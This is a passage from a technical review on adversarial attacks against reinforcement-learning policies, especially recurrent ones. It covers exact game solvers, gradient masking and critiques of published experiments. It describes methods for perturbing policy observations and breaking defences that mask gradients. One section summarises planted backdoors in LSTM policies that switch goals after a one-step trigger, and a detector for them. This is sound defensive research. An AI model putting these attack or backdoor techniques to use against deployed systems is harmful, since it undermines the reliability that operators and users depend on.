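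Each stage discounts by √γ, so that the two together discount by γ. The reward arrives at the second stage, after one extra factor of √γ, and Kaplowitz and colleagues divide it by √γ to compensate. For the reward r earned at time step t, the new game gives

(√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ · r/√γ = γᵗ r

which is its discounted value in the original task. Each strategy in one game corresponds to exactly one strategy in the other, and corresponding pairs of strategies earn the same return. An approximate equilibrium of the new game is therefore an equally good approximate equilibrium of the SA-MDP.

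To solve the new game, they adapted a method called heuristic search value iteration, which Karel Horák and colleagues had extended to one-sided games in 2023. It works with beliefs, as POMDP solvers do, but the belief now depends on the attacker's strategy. On receiving the report s̄, the agent should update its belief by

new b(s) ∝ χ(s̄ | s) b(s)

and χ is what the attacker is free to choose. The solver has to work out both sides' strategies together.

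The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game at each belief. These bounds start at the worst and best returns that the rewards allow. Starting from the initial belief, the solver treats the current stage as a small game, uses the bounds to estimate the value of later play, and solves the stage by linear programming. The solution tightens both bounds at that belief. The solver then moves to the next belief where the remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by the probability of reaching that belief, is largest, and repeats the process. Once the gap along a path is small enough, the solver returns to the initial belief and explores again. It stops when the bounds at the initial belief differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

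The lower bound comes with a policy that earns at least that much against every permitted attack. To follow this policy, the agent must remember its reports and actions, but it doesn't need to know the attacker's strategy or even its own correct belief. The agent in the worked example lacked this guarantee because it relied on the figure of 30 per cent. The upper bound comes with an attack that holds every policy to at most that return. Neither bound involves a neural network or a gradient, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

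### Exact results for small tasks

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a policy may be vulnerable. Its neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, or the policy itself may be a poor choice when observations can be false. Exact computation on small tasks isolates the second reason because the policies are tables rather than neural networks.

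In the two grid results described earlier, only one side adapts. The victim's policy is fixed on Russo and Proutiere's 6 by 6 grid, where the gradient attack fell short of the best one, and the attacker is fixed on Zhang and colleagues' grid with traps. An attacker who studied the eight-state controller that escaped those traps would face an MDP in which each state combines a grid square with one of the eight memory values. The attacker could easily compute its best reply, and the controller's near-perfect score against the old attacker does not show how well it would do against this new one.

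Kaplowitz and colleagues computed results for the case where attacker and policy both adapt. Their smallest example is a two-step game. The agent first chooses between two routes. Route A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and route B leads to state 1 or state 2. The agent then receives a report that may be false and chooses a final action, a, b or c. The rewards are as follows.

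| True state | Reports the attacker may give | Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 or 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An attacker with memory knows which route the agent took. It can always report 3 after route A and 2 after route B, so the reports carry no information. The agent's best final action is then b, which earns 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of 0. No attacker can force a lower average, because an agent that always plays b averages 0 whatever the reports are. The value of the game is exactly 0, and the solver's answer matched this to about eight decimal places.

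A memoryless attacker must use the same rule for state 2 on both routes. If it always reports state 2 as 3, it can hide the truth on route A. But on route B a report of 3 can only mean state 2, so an agent on that route earns 2 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, averaging 1. If it always reports state 2 truthfully, it can hide the truth on route B, but an agent on route A averages 1. The attacker does best by giving each report half the time, which holds the agent to 0.25 on either route.

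The agent's value therefore falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gain memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that the agent is strictly worse off against an attacker with memory, even if it has memory too. That is correct, but the comparison changes both players at once, and the whole drop comes from the attacker's memory. The agent's own memory makes no difference in this game because it can play optimally without any. Against the best memoryless attacker, it can pick a route and then respond to the report by a fixed rule. Against an attacker with memory, it can always play b.

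Even the figure of 0.25 depends on who commits first. The agent earns it when a memoryless attacker fixes its rule and the agent then plays its best reply. Kaplowitz and colleagues list one such reply, in which the agent takes route A and answers report 1 with a, report 2 with b and report 3 with c. If the attacker could respond to this policy, it would report state 2 as 3 and state 3 as 1. The agent would then lose 1 in state 2 and 2 in state 3, for an average of −1.5.

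In practice, the policy usually commits first, because its weights are fixed after training and an attacker can then study them. When it does, giving both sides memory can never lower the return that the best policy guarantees. The best attack on a memoryless policy needs no memory, so giving the attacker memory does not lower a memoryless policy's guarantee, and an agent with memory can always ignore it. In the two-step game, the best guarantee in this order is 0 with or without memory. The fall from 0.25 to 0 measures how much the attacker loses by being memoryless when it has to commit first, so it is not evidence against recurrent policies.

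### Twelve decisions in Freeway

The largest game that Kaplowitz and colleagues report on by name is Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They let the agent make 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames, so the task covers about six seconds of play. They listed every state the agent could reach in that time and merged states that behave identically.

The attacker had no power under Freeway's normal start, because the game always began the same way and the agent could work out the best sequence of actions in advance and play it without looking at the screen. To make observations matter, Kaplowitz and colleagues ran the game for a random length of time before the agent took over, and searched for two starting positions whose screens were similar enough for the attacker to make one look like the other. The agent began in either position with equal probability. The two screens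 differ by 487 in Euclidean distance, which is within the attacker's budget of 500. Spread evenly over the screen, that budget would change each pixel by about 2.7 grey levels out of 255.

The resulting values were:

| Attacker | Memory | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.857 |
| Present | Both sides | 0.817 |
| Present | Neither side | 0.759 |

The solver's bounds place the middle value between 0.8166 and 0.8169. The value without memory is approximate. The attack lowers the agent's value by 0.098 when neither side has memory and by 0.040 when both do, so giving both sides memory reduces the loss by about three fifths. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to detect manipulation. A plausible mechanism is that the two starting positions lead to different later screens, and an agent that remembers its earlier reports, unlike one that sees only the latest,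 can work out which start is consistent with all of them.

This comparison also changes both players at once, so it gives only a minimum for how much the agent's memory helps. Extra options can't hurt an attacker who uses them well, so if only the attacker gained memory, the agent's value would stay at 0.759 or fall. Giving the agent memory too would then raise its value to 0.817. Against an attacker with memory, the agent's own memory therefore adds at least 0.058 here, subject to the error in the approximate figure.

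Of the exact results, the Freeway result is the best evidence that memory can make a policy more robust. The attacker knows everything, has its own memory and plays optimally, so the advantage can't be due to a weak attack. But the evidence is narrow, because the problem uses only two starting positions, which the experimenters chose because an attacker could make one look like the other. The attacker also had to replace one real game screen with another, whereas an FGSM attack on an Atari policy adds a pattern of pixel changes that matches no screen in the game. The result is not evidence about whether memory helps a neural network resist such patterns.

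### Why memory can help either side

The two games differ in what is useful to remember. In Freeway, it is the environment's past: the attacker knows from the beginning which start the agent had, while the agent doesn't, though later reports can help it find out. In the two-step game, everyone knows the first state, so no earlier reports are worth remembering. The useful information is the agent's choice of route, which the agent already takes into account when it plans its response but a memoryless attacker cannot use.

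The agent's memory can also change which states the attacker lies about. Kaplowitz and colleagues sketch a task in which one state earns no reward and always leads to the same next state. If the agent recognises the first state, it knows what comes next and can ignore the next report. If adding another state makes the first harder to recognise, the attacker has a reason to lie at a step where a wrong action loses the agent little reward, because the lie will leave the agent unsure at the following step. They did not solve this example, and they say that even its best memoryless policy is difficult to find by hand.

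Kaplowitz and colleagues say that, in theory, giving both the agent and the attacker memory could raise or lower the agent's value. The two-step game confirms this for equilibrium values in which a memoryless attacker may commit first. However, the return that a policy can guarantee once the attacker has seen it can only rise or stay the same. Neither result applies directly to a trained recurrent policy, which may not have learned when to ignore its memory.

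### How far exact solution can go

The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, and the solver's running time grows with it. Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the running time on randomly generated games in which the agent has four actions and the attacker can report the true state or either of its neighbours. For games of up to 8 steps, the times are averages over five games.

| Steps | States | Time | Explorations from the start |
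|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | Under 0.01 seconds | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes | 18,000 |

They estimate that adding two steps multiplies the time by 20 to 30, but the last two increases in the table are larger, about 35-fold and 42-fold. If the time grew by another factor of 42, a 12-step game would take about a day on the same laptop processor. Memory would probably run out first, since the 10-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes.

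Freeway also has 12 steps, but the solver took only 2.07 seconds. After merging equivalent states, it had to distinguish only 5,242 situations from the agent's point of view, compared with 87,375 in the random 8-step games. A task's structure can therefore matter more than its length. Kaplowitz and colleagues take the Freeway result as a sign that the method can handle problems of realistic size. That seems optimistic, because the test covered a few seconds of one game with two possible starts, while the control tasks and Atari games used to test trained policies run for hundreds or thousands of steps.

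Long tasks cause a second difficulty, because they require a discount factor close to 1. The proof that the solver will finish uses a spacing between beliefs, and assumes that the solver may have to explore beliefs that lie only that far apart. The spacing must be smaller than

(1 − √γ)² ε / (Rmax − Rmin)

where ε is here the tolerance on the value, not the attacker's budget. With γ = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 2.5 billionths. A search that fine would never end in practice. The solver converged far sooner than the proof requires in every game they report, but they recommend it only for short and moderately long tasks.

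For larger problems, they propose limiting how far ahead the solver looks or replacing its exact values with neural networks trained by self-play. Either change would remove the guarantee that the solver's bounds contain the true value. The result would then depend on how well both players were trained, as it does in experiments with learned attackers.

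## Analysis of gradients: why a recurrent policy may resist attack

A trained LSTM policy that acts for thousands of steps is far too large for the exact solver. We can instead trace a small perturbation through the network and calculate how far it moves the policy's actions, both immediately and at later steps. This analysis suggests four reasons why a gradient attack might do less damage to a recurrent policy than to a memoryless one. The policy's memory may dilute false observations. The attacker's gradient may leave out effects that arrive later, through the hidden state. The network's gates may flatten the gradient, so that it no longer leads to damaging perturbations. Finally, the policy may respond more smoothly to its input, which may be unrelated to memory.

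Dilution and smoothness are properties of the policy, so a better attacker would still face them, while the other two are faults in the attack.

### Dilution of false observations

The simplest memory is a running average. Suppose that the observation x(t) is a single number and that the policy acts on

h(t) = 0.8 h(t−1) + 0.2 x(t)

A perturbation of size ε would move the input of a memoryless policy by the full ε. It moves h by much less, at least at first:

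| Step | One perturbation, at step 1 | The same perturbation at every step | Perturbations that alternate in sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20ε | 0.20ε | 0.20ε |
| 2 | 0.16ε | 0.36ε | −0.04ε |
| 5 | 0.08ε | 0.67ε | 0.15ε |
| 10 | 0.03ε | 0.89ε | −0.10ε |

The memory removes four fifths of the immediate effect of a single false observation, but after ten perturbations in the same direction it removes only about a tenth. A single perturbation of size ε has effects of 0.2ε, 0.16ε, 0.128ε and so on at successive steps. These add up to ε, so the filter spreads the error over time without reducing the total.

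Perturbations that alternate in sign largely cancel, which may weaken gradient attacks. FGSM perturbs observations to make the action the policy currently prefers less likely. A policy that balances a pole on a cart keeps switching between pushing left and pushing right, so the perturbations may keep reversing direction too. If a recurrent policy resists attack by diluting perturbations over time, it should do well against an attacker who perturbs observations rarely or keeps changing direction, and should lose most of its advantage against one who pushes steadily in the same direction.

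Dilution slows the policy's response to real changes as much as its response to false readings. If the true reading jumps by 1, h moves by only 0.2 at once and by 0.67 after five steps.

An LSTM learns its own version of the two coefficients. Its memory cell c follows

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

where g is new content computed from the observation and the previous hidden state, and the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1. The running average corresponds to f = 0.8 and i = 0.2. If the gates stay constant, a steady push that changes g by ε at every step eventually moves c by

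ε · i / (1 − f)

which is ε for the running average. With f = 0.95 and i = 0.2 it is 4ε, and the memory now amplifies the attack. Training without an attacker sets the gates to whatever earns the most reward on honest observations, so there is no guarantee that they dilute anything.

### What a one-step gradient leaves out

White-box attacks on policies usually backpropagate through the policy network to the current input, as *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes. The resulting gradient captures the observation's full effect within a memoryless policy network, but in a recurrent policy it misses the observation's effect on later actions through the hidden state.

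Backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks, includes these later effects. It treats the network's successive updates as one deep network and applies the chain rule to all of them. Let J(k) be the attacker's cost at step k, which rises as the victim's action gets worse. The gradient of the total cost with respect to the observation at step t is

dJ/dx(t) = Σₖ ∂J(k)/∂h(k) · [∂h(k)/∂h(k−1) · … · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t)] · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

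with the sum running over k = t, t+1, t+2 and so on. A one-step gradient keeps only the term with k = t, for which the product in brackets is empty.

In the running average, if the cost at each step is h, the one-step gradient is 0.2. The gradient over ten steps is 0.89, so the one-step gradient misses more than three quarters of the effect. But this alone doesn't weaken FGSM, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and both gradients are positive.

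Ignoring the later steps weakens the attack when their gradients differ in sign from the first. Suppose the attacker gains from a higher h now but a lower h at each of the next two steps. The one-step gradient is still 0.2, but the full gradient is 0.2 − 0.16 − 0.128 = −0.088. An attacker who follows the one-step gradient will increase x and slightly help the victim over the three steps. Adding gradients through time should therefore strengthen the attack most in tasks where what hurts the victim now differs from what will hurt it soon.

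The full gradient is hard to compute during an attack because it depends on observations that haven't arrived yet. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents a white-box attack that uses the hidden states to compute each perturbation as the input arrives. It also derives conditions under which an adversarial perturbation always exists, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee immunity. The paper focuses on signals such as speech commands, where the network's output doesn't affect its next input.

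A policy's output affects what it observes next. A false observation can change the action, which changes the state and therefore all later observations. Gradients through the network alone omit this effect, and an Atari emulator doesn't provide the derivatives needed to include it. A learned attacker discovers by trial and error how a perturbation affects later steps, through both the environment and the policy's recurrent state. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) trained an early attacker of this type, a small feedforward network that perturbs the input of a DQN policy to earn a reward the attacker chooses.

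The DQN policy had no memory, so its case also shows why a learned attacker's success is hard to interpret. Learned attackers can outperform one-step gradient attacks even on memoryless policies, solely through their effect on the environment. This explanation predicts that the gap between the two attacks will be wider for recurrent policies.

### Gradients that hide damage

An LSTM's gates are a natural place to look for gradient masking. Each gate passes its input through the sigmoid function σ, whose slope is σ(1 − σ). The slope is 0.25 when the gate is half open, but only about 0.001 when it is 99.9 per cent open or closed. At that point a small change to the input seems to have no effect, although a slightly larger one might open or close the gate.

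Suppose that an observation consists of two numbers, u and v, both currently 0, and that the attacker's cost is

J = u + σ(150v − 10)

With the gate almost shut, the gradient with respect to (u, v) is (1, 0.007). A gradient attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 therefore changes u almost exclusively and raises the cost by 0.10. Using the whole budget on v would have opened the gate and raised the cost by 0.99, about ten times as much.

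The same attack succeeds in the maximum norm. The gradient for v is tiny but has the right sign, so FGSM moves u and v by 0.1 each, and the cost rises by 1.09. Flat gates are therefore a bigger problem for Euclidean attacks than for maximum-norm attacks. Russo and Proutiere gave their gradient attack a single step of the full budget, in the same norm as their learned attacker. In their Euclidean tests, that step could have gone in a nearly harmless direction if a gate was nearly closed.

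FGSM fails completely only when the gradient is exactly zero or has the wrong sign. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found exact zeros in two image classifiers trained on voting data. The classifiers were so confident that floating-point rounding reduced the gradient to zero, and a modified loss function restored it. Neither classifier was recurrent, so an overconfident memoryless policy could presumably look robust in the same way. A fair comparison therefore has to check both the recurrent and the memoryless policy for gradient masking.

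Gradients can also vanish over time. The bracketed product in the formula above contains one factor for each step between an observation and its later effect. If the factors are typically below 1, the product shrinks exponentially. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, ran into this problem when they attacked an LSTM that predicts a speaker's gender, emotion or identity from six seconds of audio. The input had 96,000 numbers, which the network processed in 150 frames. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 numbers, or roughly the first 94 frames.

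Vanishing gradients have been claimed to be inherent in recurrent networks, but the proof doesn't quite work. It bounds each factor in the gradient by the slope of tanh and overlooks the weight matrix that multiplies it. With large weights, gradients can explode instead. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) explains the outcome by these factors and notes that the LSTM was designed specifically to avoid the problem. Still, a forget gate only a little below 1 is enough to make the gradient vanish. At f = 0.9, the direct path through the memory cell shrinks it to 0.3 per cent of its original size after 56 steps.

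To avoid the problem, Gong and Poellabauer trained a substitute network with the same early layers but convolutional layers in place of the LSTM. They computed perturbations on the substitute with two rounds of FGSM, then applied them to both networks.

| Task | ε | Error rate of the LSTM | Error rate of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
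| Speaker | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

On every task, the perturbations did more damage to the LSTM than to the network they were computed for, so the LSTM's near-zero gradients did not mean it was safe. The experiment doesn't measure how much a direct gradient attack would underestimate the LSTM's vulnerability, because it didn't include one.

The result also applies less directly to policies, because the speech classifier gives one answer at the end of a long recording, whereas a policy acts at every step. The latest observation therefore passes through only one update of the hidden state before it affects an action. Vanishing gradients over time can't protect that action from a one-step attack, though saturated gates can. Vanishing gradients can still undermine backpropagation through time, which is the obvious way to make an attack account for later effects.

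### Lessons from broken defences

In image classification, gradient masking was for a time mistaken for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

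The paper distinguishes three ways in which a defence can obfuscate gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence is randomised when it runs. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, including those that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input, as a recurrent policy does.

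PixelDefend, one of the seven, is the closest parallel to a recurrent policy because it cleans up an image with a long sequence of computations before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46 per cent accuracy under attack and dismissed attacking the whole system at once, partly because gradients would vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning process normally but replaced it with a simple approximation when they computed gradients, which reduced accuracy to 9 per cent. An attacker could try the same method on an LSTM by running the real gates forwards and using softer ones for the gradient.

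They also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not produce more successes.

The designers' own results for one defence contained a warning sign. The classifier kept 80 per cent accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67 per cent under perturbations generated on a different network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent.

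Two of these signs need adjusting for policies. A learned attacker is trained to lower the return over an episode rather than to spoil the current action, so it can beat a white-box gradient attack even when every gradient is accurate. Comparing the two attacks is informative about masking only if both optimize the same objective. With an unlimited attack budget, a classifier's accuracy should drop to zero, but a policy may earn some return without using its observations. Its return should therefore fall at least as low as the best return possible without observations.

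*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five warning signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, don't cover every case of gradient masking. A policy that shows none of them may therefore still have masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it. That approach seems right for LSTM gates, which are rarely fully shut and may be flat for some observations and steep for others.

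### A smoother response

A policy is smooth if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its actions. Russo and Proutiere attributed the resilience of their DDPG policies to smoothness and that of their DRQN policies to memory. But a DRQN policy might also be smoother than a DQN policy, in which case smoothness rather than memory would explain its resilience.

They proved a bound that connects smoothness with robustness. Let α, like D in the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, be the largest shift that a permitted false observation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let R be the largest reward in absolute value and ‖V‖ the largest absolute value of V(s) when there is no attack. At each step, the changed action probabilities cost at most 2αR in immediate reward and 2αγ‖V‖ in the value of the next state. The attack then continues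 from that state, which adds at most γ times the total loss. Hence

loss ≤ 2α(R + γ‖V‖) + γ · loss

and solving for the loss gives

loss ≤ 2α / (1 − γ) · (R + γ‖V‖)

Whether this bound is useful depends heavily on γ. With R = 1 and α = 0.01, it gives:

| γ | ‖V‖ | Bound on the loss | Largest loss possible under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

At γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees that a policy with a return of 10 keeps at least 8. At γ = 0.99, the value Russo and Proutiere used in their experiments, the bound is too loose to rule out any loss of return. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 at that value would require α to be below 0.0005.

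A more basic problem with the measure α is that it equals 1 for any two different deterministic actions, however close they are. A DDPG policy that steers at 10.1 degrees instead of 10.0 has α = 1, and so does a DQN policy that changes its choice in a single state. Most of the policies in Russo and Proutiere's experiments were DDPG or DQN policies. Smooth DDPG policies plausibly resist attack better, since nearly identical steering angles usually have nearly identical results, but this bound doesn't establish that.

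The proof also assumes a memoryless policy. The argument extends to a recurrent policy if α is redefined as the largest difference between the policy's actions after a true history and after any permitted falsification of that history. This α can be much larger than the effect of one false observation. In the running average, a single perturbation moves h by 0.2ε, but a long run of them moves it by nearly ε, almost five times as far. Measuring a recurrent policy's smoothness by perturbing one observation at a time would therefore overestimate its robustness.

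If smoothness is the whole explanation, the recurrent policy should keep its advantage against every attack with the same budget, including attacks by learned attackers. An equally smooth memoryless policy should also be just as robust.

### Memory can preserve a false observation

A recurrent policy's memory can dilute a false observation, but it can also store one indefinitely. The clearest demonstration involves backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone with control over a policy's training plants in it and later activates with a chosen signal, the trigger. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes backdoors in LSTM policies that crossed a grid to reach a destination while avoiding holes, and saw only the nine squares around them. After the trigger appeared for a single time step, the policy headed for a different destination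 for the rest of the episode.

On 17 by 17 grids with 30 holes, the backdoored policy reached the proper destination in 94.8 per cent of trials without the trigger. An ordinary policy did so in 96.3 per cent of trials, so routine testing would hardly have revealed the difference. With the trigger, the backdoored policy reached the attacker's destination in 93.4 per cent of trials.

Yang and colleagues then looked for where the network stored this information. Many hidden units did not respond to the trigger or responded only briefly. In the backdoored policy, a few moved to a new level and stayed there. When the researchers changed the values of such units by hand, the policy still avoided the holes but switched destinations. In terms of the running average, these units behave as if the coefficient on old content were 1, so the old content does not fade.

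The backdoor could also activate by accident. On an empty 23 by 23 grid, the policy went to the attacker's destination although no trigger had appeared. The recorded success rate there is 0 per cent over 1,000 trials, but the grid was the same every time, so this is one failure repeated. Around step 24, an ordinary sequence of observations had shifted the units that store the goal. Yang and colleagues regard such sequences as a kind of adversarial example for LSTMs.

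These results don't show that ordinary training produces policies with this weakness, because whoever planted the backdoor controlled the training, which an observation attacker doesn't. The ordinary policy in these experiments had no units that changed level and stayed there. Yang and colleagues do expect that some layouts would require such units even in an ordinary policy, for example if it had to remember that it was in the middle of a long U-turn. A task that rewards long memory may therefore create units that a single well-chosen false observation could switch.

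If a harmful perturbation leaves the current action unchanged, a one-step gradient assigns it almost no value. FGSM would therefore be unlikely to find it, and the policy would seem more robust than it is.

Attacks with lasting effects may at least be easier to detect. *PolicyGuard* (2026) detects backdoors while a policy is running by checking whether the policy's observations and actions fit the usual pattern. The detector scored 0.837 on the Atari game Breakout against a trigger optimised to evade it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this partly to the triggered actions leading to further unusual observations.

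### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Suppose a recurrent policy does better than a memoryless one under a one-step gradient attack. Three stronger attacks can help determine why. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the recurrent policy's advantage.

| Explanation | Gradient-free search for the same one-step aim | Gradients through time | Learned attacker that sees the hidden state |
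|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Later effects left out | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Gradient masking | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks |
| Smoother response | No change | No change | No change |

Gradient-free search is the clearest test for gradient masking. At a given step, the evaluator holds the victim's hidden state fixed, tries many perturbations within the budget, and keeps the one that changes the current action most. If it changes the action more than the gradient-based perturbation does, the gradient was misleading. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 random samples. That many is probably plenty for a simulated one-legged robot whose observation has 11 numbers, but far too few for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, where perturbations computed on a substitute network are a better choice.

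*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes a size below which provably no perturbation can change the output of a recurrent network, including an LSTM. If the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds is close to this size, gradient masking can't have made the attack miss a much smaller one.

To test whether a perturbation's later effects matter, the attacker can backpropagate through one time step, then five, then twenty, and see whether the damage grows. In a deterministic simulator, the attacker can record an episode, compute all the perturbations from the recording, replay the episode with them and repeat. If the damage grows, later effects matter. A lack of growth is only weak evidence against this, because the gradients may have vanished.

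Neither of these attacks separates dilution from an attacker's neglect of later effects, but varying how often the attacker adds a perturbation can. If dilution protects the recurrent policy, the policy should keep a clear advantage against isolated perturbations, even when the attacker has accurate gradients through time. If neglect of later effects is the only reason for the advantage, an attacker with those gradients should erase it, however rare the perturbations are.

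The learned attacker is the most demanding of the three, if it can track the victim's memory. Russo and Proutiere's attacker received only the true state. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker an LSTM when the victim had one, which in principle lets it infer the hidden state. LSTM policies trained without an attacker failed badly against it, so smoothness can't have been protecting them much. A learned attacker avoids both masked gradients and the neglect of later effects, so this failure doesn't show which of the two had made the policies look stronger under gradient attacks. Training two attackers against the same policy, one with access to the hidden state and one without, would at least measure how much of the remaining resistance comes from an attacker's lack of access to the memory.

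## Control experiments on policies trained without an attacker

The claim that recurrent policies resist attack better comes largely from experiments that Russo and Proutiere ran on small control tasks in 2019. Their DRQN policies lost less return than their DQN policies under a gradient attack and under a learned attacker that did not use the victim's gradients. They again reported an improvement from recurrent layers when they presented the published version in 2021. But the DRQN results come from a single recurrent policy per task, and it is unclear which policy the learned attacker trained against.

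### Four small tasks

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses a point for every step it takes. In Cartpole, a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole balanced, and it earns a point for every step the pole stays up. Both tasks offer only a few actions, so Russo and Proutiere used DQN and DRQN. They used DDPG for two tasks with continuous actions. One is a version of MountainCar in which the policy chooses how hard to push, and the other is LunarLander, in which it controls a spacecraft's engines. (They also attacked Pong, but without a recurrent victim.)

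| Task | Victims | Training steps per victim | Training steps for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 DQN, 1 DRQN | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cartpole | 3 DQN, 1 DRQN | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 3 DDPG | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| LunarLander | 3 DDPG | 30,000 | 50,000 |

Every victim came within 5 per cent of a reference score before the attacks began, and none had been trained against an attacker. The observations in these tasks include velocities as well as positions, so a policy doesn't need memory to determine which way the car or pole is moving. This removes one confounder, but it also means the LSTM had little to gain in training from learning to use past observations.

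### The two attacks

The learned attacker was itself a DDPG agent. Its network took the true state and proposed a change x to it. A final layer then shrank any change longer than the budget:

change = min(1, ε/‖x‖) · x

With ε = 0.05, a proposed change of (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1, so the layer halves it to (0.03, 0.04). The attacker added the result to the true state and showed the sum to the victim. Russo and Proutiere trained the attacker only at ε = 0.05. To test other budgets, they changed only the final layer, so the attacker's results at those budgets probably understate what a retrained attacker could do.

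For the gradient attack, Russo and Proutiere adapted a method that Anay Pattanaik and colleagues published in 2018. It finds the action that the victim's Q-function rates worst, then moves the observation in the direction that makes the victim more likely to choose that action. They found this more damaging than the method of Huang and colleagues, which only makes the preferred action less likely. To save computation, they always took one step of the full size ε instead of sampling the step size at random.

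They tested each attack on each policy with 10 random seeds and usually 30 episodes per seed. The table shows the mean loss in discounted return at ε = 0.05, relative to the return without an attack. According to the plot captions, these are the losses of the policy the attacker trained on.

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
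| MountainCar | DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Cartpole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Cartpole | DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Continuous MountainCar | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | DDPG | 0.4% gain | 17.9% |

If gradient masking were the only reason for DRQN's advantage, the advantage should shrink under the learned attack. On MountainCar it grew, with DRQN losing 43 per cent less than DQN under the gradient attack and 66 per cent less under the learned one. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that something other than masking protected the recurrent policy. On Cartpole the advantage shrank from 25 to 16 per cent, although the gap in percentage points widened from 1.6 to 2.7. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

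### Two figures for one attack

The large advantage on MountainCar depends on the figure of 49.9 per cent. But Russo and Proutiere plotted the effect of the learned attack on MountainCar's DQN policies twice at ε = 0.05, and the mean loss in the other plot is 28.5 per cent.

The lower figure, 28.5 per cent, is probably the average over all three DQN policies. Russo and Proutiere report a loss of 30 per cent, averaged over policies, on this task at the larger budget of ε = 0.07. That fits an average of 28.5 per cent at ε = 0.05 much better than one of 49.9 per cent. But the mean loss under the gradient attack is 14.5 per cent in both plots, which would be an odd coincidence if one plot covered a single policy and the other covered three.

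Suppose that 28.5 per cent is the average over three policies. The two DQN policies on which the attacker had not trained then lost, on average,

(3 × 28.5 − 49.9) / 2 = 17.8 per cent

The DRQN policy lost 16.8 per cent.

Much depends on whether the attacker ever trained against the DRQN policy. Russo and Proutiere write that they trained one attacker for each task, against one of the agent's policies. But their captions describe both the DQN and the DRQN results as losses of the policy on which the attacker trained, which would require two attackers. The appendix lists one set of training parameters per task and doesn't name the victim.

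If the only attacker trained on a DQN policy, the DRQN figure measures how well an attack built for one policy transfers to another. Comparing DRQN fairly then means using the two DQN policies that the attacker hadn't trained on either, which reduces DRQN's advantage on MountainCar from 33 percentage points to 1. If a second attacker trained on the DRQN policy, the 33-point advantage remains valid. I can't tell from the paper which happened, and I wouldn't base a claim about recurrent policies on the MountainCar figure until someone repeats the experiment.

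Transfer made little difference on Cartpole, where the DQN policy on which the attacker trained lost 16.5 per cent and the average loss was 16.8 per cent. It made more difference on LunarLander, where the corresponding figures are 17.9 and 11.8 per cent, and it seems to have mattered on MountainCar too. Russo and Proutiere, however, thought that transfer made little difference, because their plots for single policies looked much like the averaged ones.

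### One recurrent policy per task

Three hundred episodes are enough to measure the robustness of one DRQN policy fairly precisely, but they provide almost no information about how much DRQN policies vary in robustness. Training with a different random seed produces a different network, which could be considerably more or less robust.

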